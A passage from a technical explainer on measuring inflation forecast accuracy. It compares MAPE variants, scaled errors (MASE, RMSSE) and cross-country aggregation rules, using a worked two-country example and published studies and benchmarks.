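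The median also doesn't reflect how bad the worst forecasts were. B's error in period 8 could be ten times larger without changing its MdAPE of 150 percent in L. This is a serious drawback for inflation, since the worst forecasts often come during surges, when users need good ones most. Nor does the median help when a country's inflation is usually close to zero, because even the typical percentage error is then large. The choice of error measure can also change how models rank within a single series. In one comparison of twelve-month inflation forecasts in *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks* (2025), the model with the lowest RMSE, 0.75, had an MdAPE of 23 percent, while another model had an RMSE of 0.87 but an MdAPE of only 14 percent.

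The weighted MAPE, which divides the total absolute error by the total of the actual values, works better. It equals the MAE divided by average inflation. All models for a country share this denominator, so the weighted MAPE ranks them as the MAE does and no longer favors low forecasts. A single month of near-zero inflation also has little effect. In L, the weighted MAPE is 57 percent for A and 143 percent for B, and in H it is 14 percent for A and 11 percent for B.

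The evaluator should calculate the weighted MAPE separately for each country. Adding up errors and actual values over both countries before dividing gives 14 percent for A and 11 percent for B, because H supplies nearly all of both totals. The measure also fails when periods of inflation and deflation nearly cancel out, and when average inflation changes a lot over time. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise researchers for overlooking that dividing by a series' mean does not solve the scaling problem for strongly trending data. If inflation falls from 40 to 3 percent during the test period, the average is far from both the early and the late values.

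*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* proposes the logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. This treats a forecast of twice the actual value and one of half of it as equally wrong. If inflation is equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent, a forecast of 4 percent minimizes the average squared logarithm, which is more sensible than the 2 percent that minimizes MAPE. But the logarithm is undefined if the forecast or the actual value is zero, or if only one of them is negative, so this measure cannot be used for a country that moves in and out of deflation.

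### Adding one to the denominator

Another way to keep the denominator away from zero is to add a constant to it. Nason and Palasciano (2025), in *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR*, divide each absolute error by |π| + 1, where π is inflation in percent.

Nason and Palasciano's models forecast year-on-year inflation from its own past and from the past of related price series, such as fuels. The data cover 114 series, including the overall index, from 1988 onwards. They generated 10,000 random networks linking the series, estimated the models on 150 months of data at a time, and each month picked the networks with the lowest RMSE over the previous 30 one-month-ahead forecasts. They tested forecasts up to twelve months ahead from January 2010 to December 2024, and repeated this 100 times with new networks. The benchmark was an average of three autoregressive models using up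 to 2, 13 and 25 months of past inflation. The results below average the forecasts from the five best networks.

Most of the averaged network models beat the benchmark on both RMSE and MAPE, though often by less on MAPE. One of the strongest had an RMSE 14 percent below the benchmark's at one month and 17 percent below it at six months, while its MAPE was 8 and 15 percent lower. A simpler version had a six-month RMSE 8 percent below the benchmark's but a slightly higher MAPE, at 27.5 percent against 27.2.

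The disagreement between RMSE and MAPE is larger in the comparison with the Bank of England. At one to three months, the Bank's forecasts were much better on both measures. The table shows the results for longer horizons, with RMSE in percentage points and MAPE in percent. Both network models average over several lag lengths. One uses the same coefficients for every price series, and the other estimates separate coefficients for each.

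| Forecaster | RMSE, 4 months | RMSE, 5 months | RMSE, 6 months | MAPE, 4 months | MAPE, 5 months | MAPE, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Benchmark | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| Network model, shared coefficients | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Network model, separate coefficients | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |

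The model with shared coefficients beats the Bank on both measures. The one with separate coefficients has about half the Bank's RMSE at five months, but a higher MAPE than the Bank. Nason and Palasciano point out that the Bank's forecasts were very accurate in calm periods, while their own models did best in turbulent ones. MAPE gives calm periods more weight because inflation is usually lower then. But unlike RMSE, it also averages the errors without squaring them. An MAE for the same forecasts would show how much of the reversal comes from dividing by inflation.

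These results probably rest on few forecasts, because the Bank publishes quarterly and only recently extended its forecasts from three months to six. The RMSE of the model with shared coefficients drops from 0.91 at three months to 0.31 at four. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so the two figures presumably cover different dates.

Adding one to the denominator solves the problem of zeros. When inflation is 0.1 percent, a one-point error counts as 91 percent, compared with 1,000 percent under ordinary MAPE. At higher rates the constant makes little difference. British inflation peaked at 11 percent in October 2022, and the Bank of England's target is 2 percent. Under ordinary MAPE, a one-point error at the target counts 5.5 times as much as one at the peak. With the added constant, it still counts four times as much.

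The constant of one is also arbitrary, and its value can determine the ranking in a comparison across countries. The next table shows the running example with different constants, with all scores in percent.

| Constant added | L: A | L: B | H: A | H: B | Average: A | Average: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9 | 200.0 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 51.6 | 105.3 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 26.7 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 18.6 |
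| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Model A has the lower error with small constants, and model B has the lower error with constants of about 6 or more. A larger constant makes the denominators more alike, so the scores behave more like the MAE. With a constant of 100, they are almost the same as percentage errors on the price index.

The effect of the constant also depends on the units. A researcher who records 2 percent inflation as 0.02 and adds one to the denominator has added 100 percentage points. Copying the formula without checking the units can therefore reverse the ranking.

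### When MAPE is defensible

MAPE works reasonably well when inflation stays far above zero in every country and period. In Country H, where inflation never falls below 40 percent, MAPE ranks B first with 10.7 percent, the random walk second with 12.1 and A last with 14.2, the same order as RMSE. A comparison limited to countries with inflation between, say, 20 and 80 percent could use MAPE. Forecast uncertainty should also be small relative to the inflation rate, or MAPE's tendency to favor low forecasts will distort the ranking. Changes in inflation almost never meet these conditions because they cluster around zero.

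For MAPE to compare countries fairly, errors should also grow roughly in proportion to inflation. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* argues that relative accuracy is particularly relevant for data whose scatter increases as the values get larger. If typical errors are 6 points at 60 percent inflation and 2 points at 20 percent, dividing by inflation gives 10 percent in both cases. If errors are 2 points at both rates, dividing makes the country with lower inflation look three times harder to forecast.

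Finally, MAPE is suitable when equal percentage errors matter equally to the user. Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, defends this equal treatment for forecasts of national income, where one may deliberately give the United States and the Pacific island state of Tuvalu the same weight. It is harder to defend for inflation. If inflation comes out at 0.1 percent, a forecast of 0.4 percent is off by 300 percent, but a central bank with a 2 percent target is unlikely to consider that a disaster.

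The choice of measure may matter less in large comparisons. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies between error measures in a large empirical study of average rankings. Armstrong and Collopy found more disagreement, with a correlation between MAPE and RMSE rankings of 0.44 for 18 annual series and only 0.51 for 90. Cross-country inflation studies often have closer to 18 series than 90, and some of their series pass through zero. Anyone who has the forecasts can recalculate a MAPE ranking without the few periods in which inflation was closest to zero to see whether those periods determined the order.

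## Scaled errors (MASE) and the choice of scale

MAPE fails on inflation because it divides each error by the inflation rate of the same period, which may be zero or negative. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by the average size of the change in inflation from one period to the next in the training sample. An error of half a percentage point is then large in a country where inflation usually moves by a tenth of a point, and small in one where it usually moves by five points.

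### Calculating the MASE

With T periods in the training sample, the scale is the average absolute change:

scale = (|π₂ − π₁| + |π₃ − π₂| + … + |π_T − π_T₋₁|) / (T − 1)

MASE = MAE / scale

In Country L, inflation changed by 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 points over the training sample, so the scale is 0.275 points. In Country H, the changes were 12, 5, 13 and 5 points, which gives a scale of 8.75 points. The MAE columns below are in percentage points.

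| Forecast | L: MAE | L: MASE | H: MAE | H: MASE | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.13 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.33 | 1.21 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Random walk | 0.40 | 1.45 | 7 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

Model A has the lower average error, as it did under MAPE, but under MASE the errors in both countries affect the ranking. If B's forecasts for H were perfect, its average MASE would fall to 0.61, below A's. Its average MAPE would still be higher than A's, because the percentage errors in L are so large.

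Zero and negative inflation rates cause no problems for the MASE, because its denominator contains changes in inflation, not inflation itself. In period 8, when prices in L fell by 0.1 percent, A's error of 0.2 points was 200 percent of the actual value but only 0.73 times the scale. Adding one percentage point to every actual value and forecast does not change the MASE, and neither does recording them all as decimals, with 2 percent as 0.02.

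When each country has a single scale, the MASE also ranks the models within that country exactly as the MAE does. Forecasting the median therefore minimizes the expected MASE, which, unlike the MAPE, does not favor low forecasts.

The calculation fails only when inflation never changed in the training sample, which makes the scale zero. A scale close to zero is also a problem because it greatly magnifies every error for that country. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, mentions this danger and confirms that none of its 100 tasks suffered from it. Evaluators of inflation forecasts should check for it in any country with price controls or a very short training sample.

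### The case for the MASE

Hyndman and Koehler used three series to argue for the MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*: the Disney stock returns, monthly sales of a lubricant, and series N0472 from the M3-competition, a successor to the M-competition. They applied four simple methods to each series: the historical mean, the random walk and two kinds of exponential smoothing. Of their measures, only the MASE worked for all three series, because the others produced infinite or undefined values.

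The series N0472 contains the same value several times in a row. When a value repeats, the random walk forecast has an error of zero, and any measure that divides a model's error by the random walk's error in the same period becomes infinite. Inflation rates published to one decimal place often repeat too. The MASE avoids this problem by averaging the absolute changes in the series before dividing.

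A second argument for scaled errors is that they suit statistical tests of whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance. The usual test is the Diebold-Mariano test, which averages the difference between two models' losses over all periods and divides that average by its standard error. If the two models are equally accurate, the result should follow the standard normal distribution in large samples. This requires the loss differences to have a finite mean and variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, points out that scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because the scale is a constant. Percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the random walk may not, because their denominators can come arbitrarily close to zero.

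Franses checked this by simulation. He generated a series that depended equally on two variables and forecast it with two models, each using only one of them. He estimated the models on 1,000 observations, made 1,000 one-step forecasts, calculated the test for six kinds of loss, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. For squared, absolute and scaled errors, the test statistics followed the normal distribution. For the other three, they were far from normal, and their distribution changed when he changed the averages of the two variables. An evaluator who applies the standard test to percentage errors may therefore find spuriously significant differences.

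This argument favors the MASE over the MAPE, but not over the MAE. Within one country, the scale cancels out of the test statistic, so testing scaled errors gives the same result as testing absolute errors. The argument also doesn't establish whether the scale weights countries fairly.

### What a value of 1 means

The scale is the MAE of one-period-ahead random walk forecasts in the training sample. A MASE of 1 means that the model's errors in the test period were, on average, as large as the random walk's errors in the training sample. Many readers wrongly take it to mean that the model tied with the random walk on the same forecasts. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023), for example, describes any method with a MASE above 1 as worse than the naive prediction.

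That reading is wrong twice in the running example. Model B's errors in L were smaller than the random walk's, but its MASE there is 1.21 because inflation in L became more erratic after the training sample ended. Model A has a MASE of 0.91 in H, but it was less accurate than the random walk, which had a MASE of 0.80.

The misreading is more serious at longer horizons. Suppose inflation is a random walk with normally distributed shocks. The typical error of the random walk forecast then grows with the square root of the horizon. The forecast's MASE is about 1 at one month and about 3.5 at twelve months, even though no other forecast could do better.

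If inflation follows an AR(1) model with normal shocks and ρ = 0.9, the random walk forecast has a MASE of about 2.7 at twelve months ahead, and the best possible forecast has a MASE of about 2.1. A model can therefore beat the random walk by 20 percent and still have a MASE above 2.

Real data show the same pattern. *It's TIME* (2026) introduces the TIME benchmark, and on its commodity import data the listed models have MASEs from 1.45 to 1.81. All of them still beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season of the previous cycle and whose own MASE works out to about 1.87.

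Hewamalage and colleagues explain that a one-period scale compares the model's errors with errors on an easier forecasting problem, and that it makes scores for different horizons incomparable. The remedy is to match the scale to the horizon. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the scale is then the average absolute twelve-month change in the training sample. They warn that this is harder to implement and interpret. It also needs a long sample, since ten years of monthly data contain only nine twelve-month changes that do not overlap.

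The MASE corrects for how much inflation moves but only partly for how predictable those movements are, so even one period ahead the best attainable score depends on how persistent inflation is. In the AR(1) model that score is √[(1 + ρ) / 2], which is 0.97 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.87 when ρ is 0.5. A MASE of 0.97 is therefore the best attainable in a country where ρ is 0.9 but rather poor in one where ρ is 0.5.

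### One-month changes or seasonal changes

For seasonal data, the scale can average the absolute changes from the same season a year earlier, which for monthly data means averaging |πₜ − πₜ₋₁₂| instead of |πₜ − πₜ₋₁|. *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* (2019) sets out both versions and uses the seasonal one.

The choice of scale can matter a lot for month-on-month inflation. In Türkiye the monthly rate fell by 1.47 points from October to November 2026, but it was only about 0.24 points higher than in November 2025. If these changes were typical, the same forecasts would have a MASE about six times as high with the seasonal scale as with the one-month scale. When prices are not seasonally adjusted and jump in the same months every year, those predictable jumps make the one-month scale larger, which lowers every model's MASE and makes every model look good.

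Year-on-year rates have already lost most of their seasonal pattern, so the one-month change is the natural scale for short horizons. In logarithmic form, the one-month change in the year-on-year rate equals the seasonal change in the monthly rate. A one-month-ahead forecast also has the same error for either rate, because the forecaster already knows the other eleven months. The MASE is therefore the same for both. Annualising logarithmic monthly rates doesn't change the MASE either, since it multiplies both the errors and the scale by twelve.

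Forecasting software often sets the seasonal period to twelve for monthly data, which can make the MASE misleadingly low for year-on-year inflation. The scale is then the average absolute change in the inflation rate over a year, which can be large. If month-on-month inflation rates were independent of each other, this scale would be about 3.5 times the one-month scale, and every MASE would be less than a third as large. The seasonal period is therefore worth checking when a paper reports a MASE of 0.3 for one-month-ahead forecasts of year-on-year inflation, although the model may be unusually accurate.

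### Fixed, updated and squared scales

In a rolling-origin test, the training sample changes with every forecast, and the evaluator can either keep the first scale or recalculate it each time. Recalculating the scale in H as the sample grows by one period at a time changes it from 8.75 to 8.00 and then to 8.67. The MASE in H becomes 0.95 for A and 0.71 for B, almost the same as before.

The difference is larger with a short moving window during a surge. As the surge enters the window, the scale rises, so an error late in the surge counts for less than an equally large one at the start. A model that responds late to the surge therefore gets a worse score than one that forecasts its end badly. With an updated scale, the MASE can rank models within a country differently from the MAE. A fixed scale prevents this and is easier to report, although it becomes outdated in a long test.

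The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) replaces absolute values with squares. It is the RMSE divided by the square root of the average squared change in the training sample. The M5 competition, a contest in forecasting retail sales, used it. In the running example the scales are 0.296 points for L and 9.53 for H, and the scores are close to the MASEs:

| Model | L: RMSSE | H: RMSSE | Average RMSSE |
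|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| B | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The RMSSE suits users for whom the RMSE would be the right measure within one country, such as the finance ministry that needs a forecast of the mean. But squaring also makes its scale more sensitive to extreme changes, and inflation data contain some of the most extreme outliers in economics. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer the MASE where robustness to outliers matters.

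### Hyperinflation in the training sample

Suppose the records for Country H go back four periods further, to a hyperinflation in which the rates were 45, 210, 375 and 190 percent. Inflation then fell to 40 percent in period 1. The eight changes now average 87.5 points, ten times the original scale, although the forecasts and the test period are the same.

Suppose instead that inflation in H had been stable, with an average change of only 0.875 points, before it surged. The table shows how each scale affects the scores.

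| Scale for H | H: A | H: B | H: random walk | Average of L and H: A | Average of L and H: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5 (hyperinflation) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 8.75 (original) | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.875 (calm) | 9.14 | 6.86 | 8.00 | 4.81 | 4.03 |

If the training sample covers the hyperinflation in Country H, every forecast for H looks excellent. Model A's score of 0.09 suggests that it was far more accurate than the random walk, when it was in fact less accurate. The scores for H are then so small that they barely affect the average, and Country L decides the ranking almost alone. If the training sample covers only the calm years, every forecast for H looks terrible and H dominates the average. Model B then ranks ahead of A, as it does whenever the scale for H is below 2.75 points. The choice of training sample can therefore bring back the problem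 with the RMSE, that one country dominates the average.

A few extreme periods can make the scale much larger. If inflation changed by 1 point in each of 80 quarters and by 500 points in each of four others, the MASE scale would be about 25 points and the RMSSE scale about 109.

The ranking within H is the same in all three rows because all models share the scale. The choice of scale distorts only comparisons between countries and claims about how good the forecasts are in absolute terms, but these are the two purposes for which people usually choose the MASE.

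Hewamalage and colleagues describe the second case, in which the series changes abruptly just as the test begins. In their illustration, a model has a MASE above 1 and so appears worse than the benchmark, even though the benchmark's errors in the test period were larger than the model's. They conclude that evaluators must make sure the training-sample scale is reasonable for the test period.

Many cross-country inflation studies do not meet that condition. In most of Duncan and Martínez-García's countries, inflation was much less volatile in the test period than in the training sample, so a MASE would make almost any forecast look good. A training sample from the 2010s would make forecasts for the surge of 2021 and 2022 look bad.

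### Repairing the scale

The simplest fix is to calculate the scale only from the years after the reform that ended the high inflation. In the example, dropping the four earlier periods restores the scale of 8.75 and the original scores. The evaluator can still estimate the model on the full history, because estimation and scaling do not have to use the same sample.

This approach is sensitive to the choice of the window's start date. Inflation often takes several years to settle after a stabilisation, so starting a year earlier or later can change the scale substantially. The evaluator should fix the date before looking at the scores, using outside information such as the introduction of a new currency or an inflation target. A post-reform window also doesn't help if a country's inflation surges after the training sample ends.

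Replacing the average change with the median change avoids picking a date, but it works only if the extreme changes are a clear minority. In the example with 80 calm quarters and four extreme ones, the median is 1 point, as it should be. In Country H, where four of the eight changes come from the hyperinflation, the median is 81.5 points. Taking the median of the scaled errors, as some studies do, does not help, because the oversized scale has already shrunk every error.

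The other main repair is to take the scale from the test period, dividing the model's MAE by the random walk's MAE on the same forecasts. This gives the relative MAE, the counterpart of the relative RMSE. In L, A scores 0.33 and B 0.83. In H, A scores 1.14 and B 0.86. The averages are 0.74 and 0.85, so A still leads. The hyperinflation has no effect on these figures, a surge affects the model and the benchmark alike, and a value of 1 now means a tie with the random walk.

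But the relative MAE needs a reasonable number of forecasts. If the test consisted of period 6 alone, the random walk's error in L would be 0.1 points, and B's relative MAE there would rise from 0.83 to 3. B's MASE for the same period would be 1.09, close to its value for the whole test. With a single forecast per country, the relative MAE can also be infinite, a problem Hyndman and Koehler complained about.

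The choice of test years matters even in a longer test. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, forecast US inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate up to twelve months ahead, and divided each model's RMSE by that of the no-change forecast. One of their neural networks, which takes past data in twelve-month blocks, had an average ratio of 0.987 for 2020 to 2024. Without 2020 the ratio was 1.052, slightly worse than no change instead of slightly better. The LASSO, a simpler regression method, did much better in both cases, with ratios of 0.795 with 2020 and 0.821 without it.

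Chen and Wang also advise using the training data to compute any scale that combines errors across variables. Nobody can then adjust the scale after seeing the results, but for inflation in countries with a turbulent past, this advantage seems smaller than the risk of a meaningless scale. A simple compromise is to report the MASE with a row for the random walk, as in the tables above. Readers can then divide the other scores by the random walk's, and they can see at once from a random walk score of 0.08 that the scale is wrong.

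### MASE in benchmarks for pretrained models

The MASE has become a standard measure for pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of time series and then used to forecast new ones without further estimation. The most prominent benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 97 tasks from fields such as energy, transport and sales. But the "MASE" on its leaderboard differs from the one Hyndman and Koehler defined.

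*t₀* (2026), a paper on a family of such models, explains the calculation. GIFT-Eval first divides each series' errors by the seasonal naive forecast's average error in the training sample. It then divides the result by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task, and takes the geometric mean over all tasks. For a task with one series and one forecast origin, the training-sample scale cancels, leaving a relative MAE. With several series, the scale only determines each one's weight within the task.

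Papers often use "MASE" for both the unnormalised value and the normalised ratio, though *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) states explicitly that the term means the ratio from that point on. The two values can differ considerably. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), the seasonal naive forecast's unnormalised MASE ranges from 1.14 to 3.92 across eight groups of short-horizon test samples, whereas its normalised MASE is always 1.

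The table gives normalised scores from *t₀*, published in September 2026. TIME uses the same method on 98 tasks from newer data.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | 331 | 0.667 | 0.640 |
| t0-beta | 256 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 2,450 | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 | 0.698 | 0.662 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 | 0.705 | 0.669 |
| Sundial | 128 | 0.750 | 0.758 |
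| Seasonal naive | – | 1 | 1 |

TimesFM-3.0's errors on GIFT-Eval are thus about a third smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast. Model size matters less than one might expect, as *Reverso* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.706 for a model with only 2.6 million parameters. On the datasets that have tasks at all three horizons, this model scores 0.634 at short horizons, 0.699 at medium and 0.741 at long ones. The model's lead does shrink as the horizon lengthens, because the benchmark forecasts are made at the same horizon as the model's and the rise is therefore not the artefact that a one-period scale produces.

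Systems that combine or select among several models do even better. In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) ranked 130 entries by MASE on each GIFT-Eval task and averaged the ranks, as of 14 September 2026. The top two were agentic systems, which use AI agents or language models to produce or choose forecasts. The winner's average rank was 14.9, so no system was best on every task. Chronos-2 on its own came 44th.

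These scores are a poor guide to judging inflation forecasts, partly because the seasonal naive forecast is a weak benchmark for inflation. Suppose again that year-on-year inflation follows an AR(1) model with a monthly ρ of 0.9. The ordinary random walk forecast, which uses the latest rate rather than the rate a year earlier, would then have a normalised MASE of 0.37 one month ahead and 0.78 on average over months 1 to 12. A model that scored 0.67 on one-month-ahead inflation forecasts would be far less accurate than the random walk.

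Inflation is also a very small part of the benchmarks. According to *Falcon-X* (2026), fev-bench includes two tasks, from the American databases FRED-MD and FRED-QD, in which models forecast inflation together with employment and the federal funds rate. Its main score is based on a quantile loss, which has the same denominator as the MASE but measures error across the whole range of a forecast. TimesFM-3.0 leads with a skill score of 48.7 percent, so its loss is about half that of the seasonal naive forecast. If a model was trained on one of the benchmark's datasets, as an earlier version of t₀ was on FRED-MD, fev-bench replaces its result on that dataset with that of another model, Chronos-Bolt. This rule is sensible for inflation, because an accurate forecast of the 2022 surge is weak evidence of skill if the model's training data included the surge.

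*Chronos-2* (2026) comes closer to a central bank's work, with forecasts for 110 product groups in the German consumer price index from 2021 to 2025. When the model forecast each group separately, it was about as accurate as good statistical methods. It became significantly more accurate when it could also use the other groups' histories.

The MASE depends on whether the series is the price index or the inflation rate, so anyone calculating it should check which one they have. Suppose that an index near 100 rises by about 0.2 points a month, that monthly inflation usually changes by 0.1 points, and that a model's one-month-ahead errors average 0.1 points. The MASE is 0.5 on the index and 1 on the inflation rate. The forecasts are the same, but the scale for the index includes the steady rise in prices, which any model can extrapolate.

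## Combining scores from many countries into one ranking

A scale-free measure such as the MASE gives one score per country, so an evaluator still needs a rule for combining the scores. Several rules look reasonable, and the choice among them can change which forecasting method ranks first.

Cross-country inflation studies often use the relative RMSE, which is a model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. A value below 1 means the model is better than the benchmark. In the running example, with the random walk as the benchmark, model A has a relative RMSE of 0.30 in L and 1.02 in H, and model B has 0.72 in L and 0.76 in H.

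Many economists call this ratio Theil's U, after the econometrician Henri Theil, but the name is ambiguous. *Macroeconomic factors for inflation in Argentine 2013-2019* (2020) treats the relative RMSE and Theil's U as separate statistics. Duncan and Martínez-García use the name for the relative RMSE, but they put their favoured benchmark in the numerator, so a value below 1 means that the benchmark had the lower RMSE. Readers therefore need to know which model is in the numerator to interpret a table of these ratios.

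### Five rules and two winners

The ratio of averages divides a model's average RMSE over all countries by the benchmark's average RMSE. The average of ratios calculates the relative RMSE in each country first and then averages these ratios. The median is the middle country's ratio, and the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n countries' ratios. Another rule counts the countries in which the model beat the benchmark, regardless of the margin.

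| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 0.98 | 0.76 | B |
| Average of ratios | 0.66 | 0.74 | A |
| Median ratio (same as the average with two countries) | 0.66 | 0.74 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.74 | A |
| Countries in which the model beats the random walk | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | B |

The ratio of averages has no units, but it has the same scale problem as average RMSE. It equals a weighted average of the countries' ratios, with weights proportional to the benchmark's RMSE. Country H has 94 percent of the weight here, so B wins, as it did on average RMSE.

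The average of ratios weights countries equally, but a bad failure moves it more than an equally impressive success, because a ratio cannot fall below 0 but can rise without limit. Suppose a model's errors are half the benchmark's in one country and twice the benchmark's in another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, so the model looks 25 percent worse than the benchmark. If the two swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the average is again 1.25, so the benchmark now looks 25 percent worse than the model.

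Changing the benchmark can change how models rank under the average of ratios or the median ratio, but not under the geometric mean or the ratio of averages. The geometric mean of a model's RMSE ratios equals the geometric mean of its own RMSEs divided by that of the benchmark's RMSEs, so changing the benchmark multiplies every model's score by the same number. If one model's RMSE is half another's in one country and twice the other's in a second country, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 whichever model is the benchmark. *fev-bench* gives the unchanged ranking as one reason for choosing the geometric mean.

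The same argument resolves much of the problem with the MASE. A bad scale for Country H could reverse the ranking by average MASE, but it cannot affect the ranking by geometric mean, because every model's error in H is divided by the same scale. An evaluator who only wants a ranking could even use the geometric mean of the raw RMSEs.

In Gondauri's nine-country table, the geometric mean of the RMSEs relative to AR(1) is 0.99 for FPAS-ARX and 1.15 for FPAS+ζ. Dropping Türkiye, which reversed the ranking by pooled RMSE, leaves the first figure at 0.99 and raises the second only to 1.18. FPAS+ζ is clearly the weakest of the three models by this measure. FPAS-ARX and AR(1) are nearly tied, and their order depends on how the countries' ratios are combined. FPAS-ARX is ahead on the geometric mean (0.987) but behind on the arithmetic mean (1.002) and the median (1.009), and it beats AR(1) in only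 four of the nine countries.

The geometric mean still involves a judgement, because halving the error in one country offsets doubling it in another. For the company with inflation-linked payments in both L and H, halving the error in L would not make up for doubling it in H.

### Ninety-one countries

The choice of rule also matters in practice. Medeiros, Schütte and Soussi (2023), in *Global Inflation*, forecast inflation in 91 countries using monthly data from 1980 to 2019. They estimated each model on a moving window of just under 20 years and tested its forecasts from March 2000 to December 2019. They forecast average monthly inflation over the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, without seasonal adjustment.

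The random walk benchmark here repeats the latest value of the forecast target. At a one-month horizon, that value is last month's inflation rate, which is noisy and often seasonal, so the benchmark is easy to beat. At twelve months, it is the average rate over the past year, which is much harder to beat.

They compared it with six other forecasts. One was an autoregression with seasonal terms, and a second added global and regional average inflation to that model. Three machine learning methods could also use the inflation rates of all the other countries. These were the elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients), a neural network, and a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. The sixth forecast was an ensemble that averaged those three.

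The ensemble had a lower RMSE than the random walk in 86 of the 91 countries at one month and at three months, in 81 at six months and in 66 at twelve. Yet at twelve months it did worse than the random walk on both averages. The table gives RMSEs relative to the random walk at twelve months. Its last column covers all four horizons and shows how often each model had the lowest RMSE.

| Model | Ratio of averages, 12 months | Average of ratios, 12 months | Share of lowest RMSEs, all horizons |
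|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.970 | 0.979 | 28% |
| Random walk | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Ensemble | 1.013 | 1.072 | 26% |
| Neural network | 1.063 | 1.146 | 8% |
| Autoregression with global and regional inflation | 1.111 | 1.237 | 16% |
| Elastic net | 1.128 | 1.232 | 5% |
| Autoregression | 1.153 | 1.292 | 9% |

A few very high ratios explain how a model can beat the random walk in 66 countries and still have an average ratio above 1. The ensemble's highest ratio at twelve months was 4.82. In an arithmetic mean, that one country cancels out 38 countries in which the ensemble's RMSE is 10 percent lower than the random walk's, compared with only 15 in a geometric mean. Removing it would lower the ensemble's average ratio from 1.072 to about 1.03, which is still above 1, so the ensemble must have done badly in other countries too.

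All six models look worse on the average of ratios than on the ratio of averages. Since the ratio of averages gives little weight to countries where the random walk's errors are small, the highest ratios must tend to come from those countries. Some of these countries may have brought down high inflation. Average inflation in the sample was three times as high in 1980–2000 as afterwards, and the models' early forecasts relied on data from those years, while the random walk used at most the previous twelve months of data.

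Medeiros and colleagues use the ratio of averages for their main results because ratios are asymmetric, and they report that the other rule does not change their overall conclusions. This is largely right. Under both rules and at every horizon, the random forest ranks first among the six models, the ensemble second, the neural network third and the plain autoregression last. At twelve months, only the random forest beats the random walk.

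The closer results depend on the rule used to combine countries' scores. The elastic net and the autoregression with global inflation swap places at three and twelve months, and the random forest's lead over the ensemble at three months grows from 0.005 to 0.03. On the median absolute deviation of the errors from their median, which is less sensitive to outliers, the ensemble is slightly ahead of the random forest at three and six months under the ratio of averages and slightly behind under the average of ratios. The ensemble also beats the random walk at twelve months on this measure, scoring 0.927 under one rule and 0.967 under the other, so occasional large errors account for much of its poor RMSE.

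The random forest's advantage at twelve months holds under either averaging rule, but it is only 2 or 3 percent. At one month, the model's RMSE is about 26 percent below the random walk's under both rules.

### Fourteen countries, one of them Peru

Duncan and Martínez-García found that the average of the last four quarters' inflation, a benchmark forecast that requires no estimated parameters, was hard to beat in emerging economies. They compared it with nine models. Some used only past inflation, while others added an international inflation factor, industrial production, exchange rates or commodity prices. In one, the coefficients could change over time. The target was quarterly inflation at an annual rate.

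The table shows the benchmark's RMSE relative to its rivals', so values below 1 mean the benchmark had the lower RMSE. Each figure is an average over the nine comparisons.

| | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio across the 14 countries | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Countries with a ratio below 1 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Countries where the benchmark's lead is statistically significant | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

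At horizons of one year or more, the benchmark's RMSE was typically 20 to 25 percent below that of a statistical model. The benchmark also usually beat the ordinary random walk. Its advantage varied widely by country, however. In Mexico and Peru, it was significantly better than almost every rival at almost every horizon, but in South Africa it was significantly better than almost none.

At the one-quarter horizon, the result also depends on the inflation measure. With year-on-year rates, the median ratio rises from 0.95 to 1.58, and the benchmark wins in only two countries on average. An average of four year-on-year rates covers price changes over nearly two years, so it is an outdated forecast for the next quarter. At longer horizons, the benchmark still leads with either kind of rate.

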